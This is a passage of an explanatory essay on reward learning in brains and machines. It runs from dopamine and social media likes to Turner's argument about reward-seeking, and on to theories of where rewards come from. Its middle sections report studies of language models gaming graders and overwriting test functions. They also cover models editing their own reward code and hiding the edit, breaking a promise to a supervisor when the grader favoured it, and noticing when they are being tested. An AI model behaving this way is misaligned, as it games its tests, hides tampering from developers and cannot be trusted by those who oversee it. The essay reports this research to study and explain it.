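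In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) compared seven models on posts by 2,696 Twitter users. The best model, which also fitted better than Lindström's, combined reward learning with habit, meaning a tendency to keep to one's usual gap between posts regardless of likes. Habit alone could not explain the data, because people posted sooner after getting more likes than usual. But those who posted most often relied more on habit, the opposite of what one would expect if heavy posters were simply the people most driven by likes.

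Turner and colleagues found no link between these patterns and self-reported happiness. They sampled people who had taken surveys on a website about happiness, so the results may not apply to users in general. The model's measure of "habit" is also too broad, because a person who posts every Friday because a club meets on Thursdays would score as habitual.

### What a good fit leaves open

A reward-learning model can fit people's behaviour without showing that reward drives it, because the researcher decides in advance what counts as the reward. Turner and colleagues found that the same type of model fit best when they counted retweets instead of likes, so the fit does not show whether people were seeking likes, retweets or neither. A gardener who posts more when others respond may enjoy the approval, or may take the likes as a sign that the advice is useful. Both motives would produce the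 same gaps between posts.

What we can conclude from the fit also depends on which alternative models were tested. Fitting better than a model in which likes have no effect shows that likes influence posting, but not that they are the main influence. Lindström and colleagues list self-expression and building relationships among the other reasons people post. Collins's reanalysis of simple choice tasks also suggests caution, because memory and habit together looked like value learning in those tasks.

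### The "dopamine hit"

When people say that each like on social media gives them a "dopamine hit", they combine several claims, the weakest of which is that dopamine is the pleasure itself. In *Vijay Namboodiri and Ali Mohebi on the evolving story of dopamine's role* (Middlebrooks, 2024), Mohebi, who studies dopamine at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that "dopamine is not the pleasure signal" and that having as much of it as possible isn't necessarily good. He and Namboodiri, who disagrees with TD theorists about a great deal, both said that the pleasure theory survives mainly in the popular press.

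TD theory predicts a dopamine burst only when someone gets more likes than expected. If they expect ten likes and get ten, the prediction error is zero. Getting fifteen should produce a burst, and getting four should produce a dip. Once the person's expectations are right on average, the bursts and dips balance out. A notification sound might also produce a burst, because it comes unexpectedly and predicts something good, as the light did for Schultz's monkeys.

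The word "hit" also suggests a drug. In Redish's model, a drug is dangerous because it adds a dopamine surge that expectation cannot cancel. A like reaches the brain through the eyes, as a picture of food does, so it cannot add this surge chemically. Social media could still be addictive in the way gambling is, but the explanation would have to be different, such as unpredictable rewards or habit.

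Researchers also can't easily check what dopamine does when someone receives a like on social media. Diederen and Fletcher (2020), in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, explain that the usual brain scans measure blood oxygen in areas where only some of the neurons release dopamine, and that scans which track dopamine itself are too slow to detect a burst. The evidence that dopamine affects human learning is better. In an experiment they describe, volunteers who took L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, learned to pick the better option in a choice task more often, and so won more money, than volunteers who took a drug that blocks dopamine.

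### Responding to a reward without preferring it

Heroin would probably produce a powerful response in the reward system of almost anyone who took it. Most people who know this still don't want to take it, and it would be strange to tell them that they really prefer heroin, because the strength of that response indicates how they might change rather than what they prefer now. In an actor–critic, the critic's response to an outcome trains the actor only after the outcome has happened. A person who has never taken heroin acts on what other experiences have taught them and what they expect heroin would do to their life.

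One objection is that the reward system is also involved in refusing the drug. When people imagine withdrawal or losing their job, something in the brain has to register how bad that would be, and this could plausibly be the same system that responds to the drug. But preference would then depend on everything a person foresees, which is much more than the response to a single reward.

One person's preferences can also conflict. Many smokers want to smoke now but not next week. A single discount factor cannot produce this reversal, but the way people and animals discount a reward is closer to dividing it by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, a cigarette is worth 4, and refusing it brings a benefit worth 10 three days later.

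| When the smoker decides | Value of smoking | Value of refusing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the cigarette in hand | 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| Five days before | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 | 10/9 ≈ 1.11 |

Five days ahead, the smoker prefers to refuse the cigarette, but when the time comes, the smoker prefers to smoke it. People who are addicted tend to discount future rewards especially steeply. Redish describes treatments that use this reversal of preference by getting people to commit in advance. Redish also describes treatments that have people imagine future events in detail, which makes them more patient and seems to reduce drug use.

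Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish the urge that a cue triggers from ordinary wanting, in which a person has a goal and can say what it is. On their account, someone can see a syringe, feel a strong urge to use it, expect little pleasure from it, and still sincerely want to stay clean.

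## Does training on reward make a machine seek reward?

Researchers disagree about whether machines trained on reward come to seek it. Many people don't want heroin, even though their reward systems would respond to it, and some researchers think trained machines can be similarly indifferent to reward. The disagreement is easy to miss because computer scientists borrowed their vocabulary from animal learning, and "the agent maximises reward" can mean several things.

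Suppose an engineer trains a robot to tidy a room by pressing a button whenever it puts a piece of rubbish in the bin. Each press gives a reward of 1. Someone who says that this robot maximises reward might mean any of the following:

- The training algorithm increases reward. The engineer chose a method that changes the robot's policy in whatever direction brings more presses.
- The trained robot gets a lot of reward, because it behaves in a way that leads to many presses.
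- The robot pursues reward. It aims at the presses themselves, and would push the button and leave the rubbish on the floor if it could.

While the button is out of reach, a robot that pursues a tidy room may behave just like one that pursues button presses, so the engineer cannot tell from a high score which one they have built. Researchers call taking control of one's own reward signal *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through wires.

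### Can one number express every goal?

In 2004 Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the learner receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats a goal as a ranking of possible outcomes and finds that, for the hypothesis to hold, the ranking must obey the usual axioms of expected-utility theory and a further condition on how it deals with time.

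Some goals break these conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot express a goal in which two outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. It also cannot express a goal in which one thing matters more than any amount of another. For example, a designer might want a care robot never to trade a patient's safety for entertainment. If an injury counts as −1,000 and an amusing story as 1, the robot will accept a one-in-10,000 risk of injury to tell the story, because the risk lowers its expected reward by only 0.1. A larger penalty reduces the risk the robot will accept, but cannot reduce it to zero.

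In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further, hypothesising that all the attributes of intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. *Reward is Enough*, a McGill University lecture based on their paper, uses the example of a squirrel. To minimise hunger, it has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need perception, memory and even language, for example to persuade children to make less mess. The lecture also gives a real example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Earlier researchers had worked separately on recognising shapes, local tactics and endgames, but AlphaGo learned all of them by being trained to win.

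*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to combining all objectives into one number and defends methods that keep them separate. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) likens the hypothesis to radical behaviourism. The lecturer concedes that most of the simulated worlds used in research are far too simple to test the idea.

Even if the hypothesis correctly explains why an ability is useful, an intelligent agent need not care about reward. The squirrel's memory may exist because it reduces hunger over the winter, even though the squirrel is only trying to get the nut.

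### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, centres on this distinction. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Many people expected very capable systems trained on reward to become reward optimizers, but Turner thought they mostly would not.

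The argument starts from what reward does during training. In a *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts a policy directly instead of learning action values, a simple version of the update is:

change in the network = η × (reward − expected reward) × (the direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

Reward only sets the size and sign of the change to the network. If the robot saw a crisp packet, picked it up and was rewarded with a press, the update strengthens whatever in the network led from seeing the packet to picking it up. The formula doesn't itself add a concept of reward, or a desire for it, to the network. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", which makes it much less natural to assume that the robot would want it.

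Training does select for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If a robot always tidies a room with blue walls, training also favours robots that like to be near blue walls. Similarly, evolution selected animals for spreading their genes without making that their main aim.

A clever robot might still work out what the button does, but Turner expects that by then it will already care about tidy rooms. It could foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button again, and that the rubbish would stay on the floor, so it would have a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading for the same reason.

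The essay also addresses the convergence theorems, whose conditions a robot in the real world could not meet. Watkins and Dayan's proof requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, and a robot that tried everything even once would soon destroy itself. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a real-world learner will find the policy with the most reward. If a learner were certain to find it, and cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its algorithm would force it to go there and take the drug.

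The point about blue walls shows that training on reward need not produce reward-seeking, but it is a weaker reason to think reward-seeking is unlikely. A robot that only tidies one room has no need to distinguish the press from the tidying. But if a system learns to solve mazes, write sonnets and fix software, reward is present in every task, while blue walls and tidying are not. Turner acknowledged this possibility and expected agents to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward. The essay did not analyse systems that start as language models, which matters a great deal now that the most important systems do.

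### Planners, and learners inside learners

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. Other systems do search for reward. AlphaGo searched possible continuations and favoured moves with a high estimated chance of winning. A developer can also have a language model write sixteen answers and return the one scored highest by a *reward model*, a network trained to predict people's ratings. The combined system selects for the reward model's score every time someone uses it, whatever the language model would have done alone.

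A system can plan for reward without wireheading, though. AlphaGo's model contained only the board and stones, so it could not plan to tamper with the computer that recorded the result.

Critics also point out that a simple training method can produce a more sophisticated learner. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they occasionally swap odds. A network that receives no information will learn to pull whichever lever was better during training. If the odds swap after training stops, it will keep pulling the same lever, even though that lever is now worse.

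If the network has a memory and receives the rewards from its recent pulls as input, training it by the same policy-gradient method over many swaps can teach it to change levers without any further change to its connections. If there is a 1% chance that the levers have just swapped, three misses in a row raise that chance to about 39%, and a fourth to about 72%. A network that had learned to use its memory well would therefore switch after the fourth miss.

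This network uses reward as information about what to do next. If an experimenter fed it false rewards for pulling the empty lever, it would pull that lever. Turner's description of the outer training method could be entirely correct, and the network would still be following reward. The argument therefore cannot rule out reward-seeking even where Turner meant it to apply, although the example doesn't show how often large networks develop such a learner.

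Turner criticises standard introductions for describing reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward signal, and recalls believing, even while doing a doctorate on the subject, that trained agents aim at reward. Defenders of the textbooks reply that this wording correctly describes the task the designer gives the algorithm, and that researchers would replace an algorithm that did it badly. Neuroscientists who write that animals try to obtain rewards usually mean cheese and water, which animals do pursue. Both uses of "reward" are sound, but they refer to different things, so the fact that rats pursue cheese is not evidence that a program pursues a number.

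### How language models learn from reward

Developers first train language models to predict text, then train them further with reward, mostly by policy gradients. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a *grader* scores them. The grader may be a set of tests for code, a program that checks a mathematical answer, or another model. The training algorithm then makes the words in higher-scoring answers more likely and those in lower-scoring answers less likely.

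The algorithm needs an expected reward to define "better". Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, usually gets it from a critic, a second network that predicts reward while the model is writing the answer. Developers can train the critic on the reward the answer eventually receives or on temporal-difference (TD) targets, which include the critic's own next prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, has no critic and uses the average score of several answers to the same problem.

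Suppose a model writes eight answers and the grader accepts two, so the average reward is 0.25. The original form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.43 here.

| Answers | Reward | Reward minus average | After dividing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 accepted | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 6 rejected | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If the grader accepts all eight answers or none, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Every word in an accepted answer also gets the same credit, including any mistakes that didn't matter. Turing's pleasure-pain machine of 1948 had the same fault. GRPO compensates by training on many answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a fairly small experiment, used 300 training steps per run, with 32 mathematics problems per step and eight answers per problem, or 76,800 answers per run. A limit on each update kept a word's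 probability from going far above 1.28 times or far below 0.8 times its previous value.

The analogy with dopamine partly holds. The 0.75 in the table is a reward prediction error, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. But GRPO makes no new predictions during the answer, so it has nothing like the dopamine burst at a light that signals juice. A critic can provide such a signal. If its prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.8 when the model finds the key step of a proof, the error of 0.5 can credit that step before anyone grades the answer. This is close to the actor–critic that balanced a pole in 1983. However, developers often choose settings that add up all the errors from each word to the end of the answer. The intermediate predictions then cancel, as they do in Sutton's TD(1), leaving the final reward minus the prediction at that word.

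The analogy with Q-learning is even weaker, because these methods do not learn action values or take a maximum over them. Developers also usually stop training a model before they release it and do not use the critic afterwards. A language model answering a customer's question therefore typically receives no reward, whereas an animal's dopamine neurons keep responding throughout its life.

### Cheating the grader

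A grader is an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) defines *reward hacking* as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly without being the intended behaviour. If one of the two accepted answers in the table were wrong, training would strengthen it exactly as much as the correct one.

To measure this, researchers compare the grader with a more reliable check that isn't used in training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested its model every ten steps on 100 problems, twice each, and counted wrong answers that the judge accepted. It treated exploitation of a loophole as having begun when the share of these answers had risen by at least five percentage points at two tests in a row. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained models on 1,461 programming tasks with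 a leaky grader and used a strict one only for auditing, since a program that passes the leaky grader but fails the strict one may have cheated.

Once a model finds a way to cheat, cheating can spread quickly through its responses. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learning to program could make its program pass every time by defining its own version of the function that ran the tests. By the end of ordinary training, 49.8% of its responses to the prompt used in training did this and gave a wrong solution. Adding a method meant to keep training from changing the model's general character suppressed the cheating and preserved the gains in accuracy, with no need to detect the cheats or redesign the reward.

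Agents also cheat outside training. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading AI agents machine-learning tasks that contained deliberate shortcuts to a high score. Judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed the need for valid results reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points. Agents often submitted work that they had recognised as invalid, so misunderstanding cannot explain all of the cheating. But the tasks were artificial and covered only three kinds of shortcut, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

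None of this proves that a model pursues reward. A model that has learned to get a high score by overwriting the tests may do so whenever it sees tests, even if the score is not its goal. Thorndike's cats similarly licked themselves whenever they were in a certain box.

Wireheading is a narrower kind of reward hacking in which the learner tampers with the channel through which it observes its reward, according to *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025). Better graders can prevent other kinds of reward hacking, but to prevent wireheading a designer has to keep the learner from controlling the signal. In the paper's experiment, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, graded their own work on three tasks. When the grade determined the reward, the models learned to give themselves perfect scores of ten and ignored the task. Separating the grade from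 the reward mostly solved the problem.

A model that learns to give itself tens is wireheading in its behaviour, but Turner's account explains this well. When the model happens to give itself a ten, it gets more reward, and the update makes tens more likely. This can happen without the model planning to capture the reward signal, or even representing that the signal exists.

In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic looked for more deliberate reward-seeking. It trained models on a series of tasks that they could cheat on in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery. In the last task, a model could edit a copy of the code that set its reward. Some models did so without any training on that task, and some altered a file to hide the edit. This showed that reward tampering could arise from milder cheating, but the models tampered in only a very small fraction of trials, even though the researchers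 had designed the earlier tasks to encourage cheating.

### Do models act on what they think the grader wants?

Newer experiments examine models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write before answering. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI analysed part of the training of its o3 model, before any safety training. "Metagaming" means reasoning about how someone might score or monitor a task when this is not part of the task's own scenario. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On alignment tests that o3 had not trained on, the share of responses in which it mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming more broadly also increased on ordinary tests of ability, and in one environment where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

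In a task that tempted the model to falsify records, later training reduced metagaming from 54.9% of responses to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had stopped thinking about graders in the first task or had only stopped writing about them. The behaviour was rare in real use, with confirmed cases in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

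*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model may write about a grader and then ignore it, or follow it without mentioning it. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and observed their behaviour.

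Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents implied, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. The documents had to include the users' opposite preference because a model that aimed to please users might otherwise infer from the grader's preference that users liked the same quotation marks.

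The documents described preferences but never how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified that party, although a model trained to please users sometimes appeared to favour the grader slightly.

They then applied the method to early and late versions of o3 from the same stage of training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

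| Version of o3 | Documents imply that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents imply that the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version was therefore honest mainly when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. It also increasingly sided with the grader on neutral questions of coding style as training went on, while its preferences between other parties changed much less.

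Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that cheated on programming tests. Switching the documents changed one choice of style in the grader's favour by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 points in the cheating version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the figure rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so a narrow habit of tampering with tests cannot easily explain the change.

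This is the best evidence so far that training on reward can make a model follow its grader in general. It is also a problem for Turner's original argument, which assumed that an early learner has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. A language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and exams before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner has accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously.

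The study has important limits. The rise during training was observed in a single run of one older model, and most of the tasks were short. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. A reader commenting on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* on LessWrong suggests that such tasks resemble schoolwork, and that models associate schoolwork with grades because people do. This could explain where the idea of a grader comes from, but it would explain the rise during training only if training also strengthened the association, which is close to what the researchers concluded.

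Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 came to distinguish internally between environments that were easier and harder to exploit. When Anthropic weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored.

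A model might please a grader because it has learned to value approval for its own sake, or because it expects a low score to lead to changes that would interfere with some other goal. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both motives. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an attempt to separate them by reading a model's reasoning, but the reasoning contained so many layers of guessing about what others wanted that it would support almost any interpretation.

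Under Turner's test, a model must choose between reward and the task. A model that breaks the promise still finishes its work, so it has not made that choice. One of Højmark and colleagues' examples comes closer. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so it shows that such choices happen, but not that models make them reliably enough to meet Turner's definition.

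### Does sharing an algorithm give machines feelings?

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that if animals and programs learn in the same way, perhaps a program's rewards and penalties matter morally too. Pleasure and pain teach animals what to seek and avoid. Brains seem to learn this using something like TD learning, which many programs also use. Tomasik concludes that today's programs matter far less than animals, including insects, but more than nothing. Their combined moral importance could be large because people may run enormous numbers of them.

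Tomasik illustrates the worry with a program that learns to balance a pole. The program gets a reward of 0 when the pole is nearly upright, −1 when it leans and −1,000 when it falls. If a scientist gave a small animal mild shocks whenever the pole leaned and a massive one when it fell, most people would be appalled.

The comparison depends on treating a negative number as something like a shock, which the mathematics of learning does not support. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward does not change which actions are best. With a discount factor of 0.9, it raises every value by 10. Suppose the original reward is −1 and the predictions before and after it are both −5. The TD error is −1 + 0.9 × (−5) − (−5) = −0.5. With the extra 1, and starting values raised by 10 to match, the error is still 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. Every other error is also unchanged, so a program that receives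 only punishments can learn in exactly the same way as one that receives none, and the learning algorithm could not explain why one suffered if the other did not.

If dopamine drives wanting and not liking, as Robinson and Berridge maintain, then the dopamine signal is not pleasure, and the TD error's resemblance to it is no reason to think that the error is pleasure. Tomasik accepts that learning is different from liking, and that people learn many things unconsciously, such as the movements for buttoning a shirt. A person can also carry out TD learning for three states with pencil and paper, and few would think that the arithmetic produces any feeling. What makes an animal's learning matter morally probably includes more than the update rule.

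Tomasik also doubts that the argument applies to every kind of reward learning. The argument is strongest for methods that learn values, because those most resemble what brains seem to do, and it is unclear whether animals use policy gradients. Evolutionary methods try many programs and discard the worst, so no single program has to undergo the consequences of its mistakes. Since developers mostly train language models with policy gradients, the resemblance to dopamine is weak evidence about whether those models have feelings.

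Wants are a separate question, because a being's goals might give it interests. If Turner is right about a particular system, its goals are not the reward that trained it, and adding up its rewards would not show how well its life was going. If anything frustrated the tidying robot, it would be a locked bin rather than a broken button. If a model does pursue its grader's approval, as the late version of o3 sometimes seemed to, approval might be one of the things it wants. But Højmark and colleagues measured how beliefs affected behaviour, and their results don't settle whether a machine can want anything in the morally important sense.

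## Can the brain's reward system guide the design of AI reward functions?

Temporal-difference (TD) learning and Q-learning explain how to learn from reward, but not where reward comes from. The mathematics works for almost any reward function, so a program given −1 for winning a board game and +1 for losing will learn to lose. No designer chose the rewards for Schultz's monkeys, yet something in them made juice rewarding, and something in people makes them care about fairness and friends. Some researchers hope that finding the source of these rewards would help designers write better reward functions for AI.

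### Evolution as the designer

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) proposed in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that evolution selects reward functions for the behaviour they lead to. An animal's own brain generates its reward signals, rather than receiving them from the environment as in textbook diagrams, so evolution can shape them as it shapes the rest of the body.

To make this exact, they imagined a learner, a range of environments it might live in, and a *fitness* score for its whole life. The best reward function gives the highest average fitness over lifetimes of learning in many of those environments. The learner never receives the fitness score and learns only from the reward.

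They tested the idea in a small simulated world. Walls divided a grid of 36 squares into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed from one life to the next. Each time the agent ate, it stopped being hungry for one step and its fitness rose by 1. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink the agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The agents used Q-learning and lived for 75,000 steps. Of the 3,240 reward functions that Singh and colleagues tried, this one produced the highest fitness:

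| State of the agent | Reward per step |
| --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

The agents were hungry nearly all the time, so the first two rows matter most. Thirst lowers a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 per step, although it does not affect fitness directly. Every reward function that beat the best one based on eating alone included such a penalty. The penalty also had to be about the right size, because agents penalized too heavily for thirst drank so much that they ate too little.

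With unlimited time, a reward for eating should in theory be enough, because drinking makes eating possible and Q-learning would therefore give drinking a high value. But an agent with only one lifetime does better if its reward function also penalizes thirst from the start. It still has to learn where the water is, because that differs from one lifetime to the next.

Another experiment put the food in boxes. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised hunger slightly less while a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents with this reward learned to open boxes while there was still nothing to eat, which a psychologist would probably have called play. As a result, they could already open the boxes when food appeared.

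Singh and colleagues chose the measure of fitness and tried every reward function on a list, rather than simulating evolution itself. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) comes closer to doing so, because its rewards evolve as simulated agents are born and die. When food was too plentiful, evolution stopped, presumably because even agents with poor rewards survived. Rewards for less important foods were also less stable than those for normal food.

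The main lesson for AI is that the best reward function may not closely resemble the designer's goal. Evolution produced good reward functions through a process in which many animals with bad ones died, and designers of powerful machines should not rely on that kind of trial and error.

### What in a person is the reward?

Nature doesn't award points as a video game does, so an animal has to work out for itself how good an outcome is. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) calls this difficulty the "reward paradox". Even the taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, and the animal must determine its value. That value also depends on the individual and their current state. A hamburger is worth less to someone who has just eaten, to someone nervous about an exam, and to a vegetarian. The body can measure hunger and thirst, but these signals don't obviously explain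 why people work for years to prove a theorem or win an election.

Their solution starts from older theories in which the body regulates quantities such as water and energy around a desired level, or *setpoint*. The reward of an event is how much closer it brings the animal to its setpoints. Suppose an animal is three units short of water and one unit short of food. Its distance from its setpoints is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16. A unit of water reduces the distance to 2.24, a reward of about 0.93, while a unit of food reduces it only to 3, a reward of 0.16. Once the animal has enough water, more of it brings no reward. In a typical laboratory task, a thirsty monkey works only for juice and the session ends when it has had enough, so this theory and the ordinary one make nearly the same predictions.

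Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn setpoints for things like financial security, moral worth and professional status. This would account for why people work hard to finish a puzzle even when finishing it is the only reward. But their proposal doesn't explain how a person acquires one setpoint rather than another.

Research on food supports the bodily part of the theory. According to *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (2025), food and drink are ultimately rewarding because of signals that arise inside the body after swallowing and reflect energy, nutrients and water. Earlier signals help the animal learn and plan, but cannot keep a food rewarding by themselves. When a monkey drinks juice, the taste may therefore be a prediction of reward rather than the reward itself.

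In *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind*, the philosopher Julia Haas (2022) describes two complementary possibilities for where rewards come from: evolved mechanisms for basic rewards and learned setpoints for the rest. She stays neutral, assuming only that the mind somehow assigns rewards to what it senses without the person being aware of it.

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at the University of Massachusetts, argues that the puzzle comes from asking one thing to do two jobs. Reward has to be a signal simple enough for an innate mechanism to produce. It is also supposed to be what the person is ultimately trying to get. The obvious candidates can each do only one of these jobs:

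- **Innate signals**, such as those from food, sex and injury, are simple enough to train a brain. But if they are what people ultimately want, then love and science are just ways of getting them, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces the signal.
- **Acquired goals**, such as the happiness of one's children, are things people really do want. But people have to acquire them somehow, presumably by learning, and on this view learning already needs a goal to aim at.

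De Font-Reaulx proposes instead that reward signals are *evidence* about how good things are. The brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the light. In the same way, the pleasant signal from a doughnut raises the brain's estimate of the doughnut's value, and reading that it contains 600 calories lowers that estimate. A person who understands this has no reason to press the button, since the signal it produces would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion.

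The theory fits the way people talk about temptation, and it works with TD learning if the signals are right on average. If the goal is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, TD learning will settle on the wrong values. To notice the mistake, the brain needs another source of information about what is good. The theory does not specify that source, and an engineer building such a mind would have to supply it. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* points out that people treat things as valuable in several different ways, so anyone who wants an AI to learn human values must first decide which of these to teach it.

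### A learner and a teacher in the same brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks innate signals are enough. In his theory, the brain has two main parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and striatum, has almost no knowledge at birth and gradually builds a model of the world. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It controls reflexes and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

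In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from the brain's reward signals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything people can.) In his theory, people come to want the things in the world that have tended to precede reward, not only the signals themselves, so the theory is consistent with some people refusing heroin.

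An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the theory's hardest problem. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire feels ashamed, and the shame presumably involves a negative reward. But the steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist and no advance information about which neurons in a particular person's cortex will come to represent one.

Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains perhaps hundreds or thousands of predictors, which he calls *Thought Assessors*. Each learns to forecast one thing the steering subsystem is about to do, such as raise goosebumps, start crying or give a reward. His best-developed example is laughter. A baby laughs when it detects a little danger but is basically safe, as when someone tickles it. A predictor learns which thoughts come before laughter, and over the years these come to include thoughts about jokes and awkward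 silences. The steering subsystem can respond to the prediction without understanding the joke.

The predictors learn much as in TD learning, but Byrnes doubts that the brain follows the textbook version. In *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, he compares two rules for what a prediction should move towards, leaving out discounting:

- textbook: the present reward plus the next prediction
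- Byrnes: the present reward if there is one, and otherwise the next prediction

The textbook rule learns the sum of all future rewards, while the other learns only the next reward, whenever it comes. Suppose a stubbed toe gives a reward of −1 for every second it hurts. If it hurts for 20 seconds on one day and 40 on another, the sums are −20 and −40, but the next reward is −1 both times. Byrnes says that he does not remember the longer pain as twice as bad, and that five minutes later he could not say which was which. He thinks the real rule is closer to the second, though not identical to it.

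His memory of a stubbed toe is weak evidence against a theory supported by decades of experiments. But most of those experiments gave one reward per trial, and in that case the two rules make the same predictions within a trial. A better test would compare dopamine responses to a cue for one drop of juice with responses to a cue for several drops in a row.

Byrnes has withdrawn much of the detail. He now says that an early essay he wrote on dopamine contains important errors, including most of its anatomy and its explanation of how the brain calculates prediction errors. When he revised his series in July 2024, he removed much of the anatomy and wrote that he had been confused about many things in 2022. He also dropped one of his arguments based on the variety of dopamine neurons, because Nathaniel Daw had convinced him that the 2019 recordings from mice in a virtual maze had another explanation.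 He still divides the brain into learning and steering systems, and still doubts the textbook rule.

The evidence for that division is suggestive. The Asterisk essay cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there. But those regions also control breathing, temperature and many reflexes, which might require many cell types anyway. Experiments on particular drives provide more direct evidence. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found hypothalamic circuits in mice that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact afterwards. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, so at least one brain seems to have many separate teaching signals.

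Byrnes also argues that if a program that plans and learns from reward always gets a reward of zero, it will act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. This shows that such a program needs a reward function to develop any goals, but it doesn't show that people learn in the same way. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would probably reject Byrnes's starting point, since they think the cortex has innate structure. Animals can also inherit behaviour as well as rewards, as Watkins's example of young cuckoos shows, though Byrnes can attribute some of that behaviour to the steering subsystem.

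### The dispute over learning from experience

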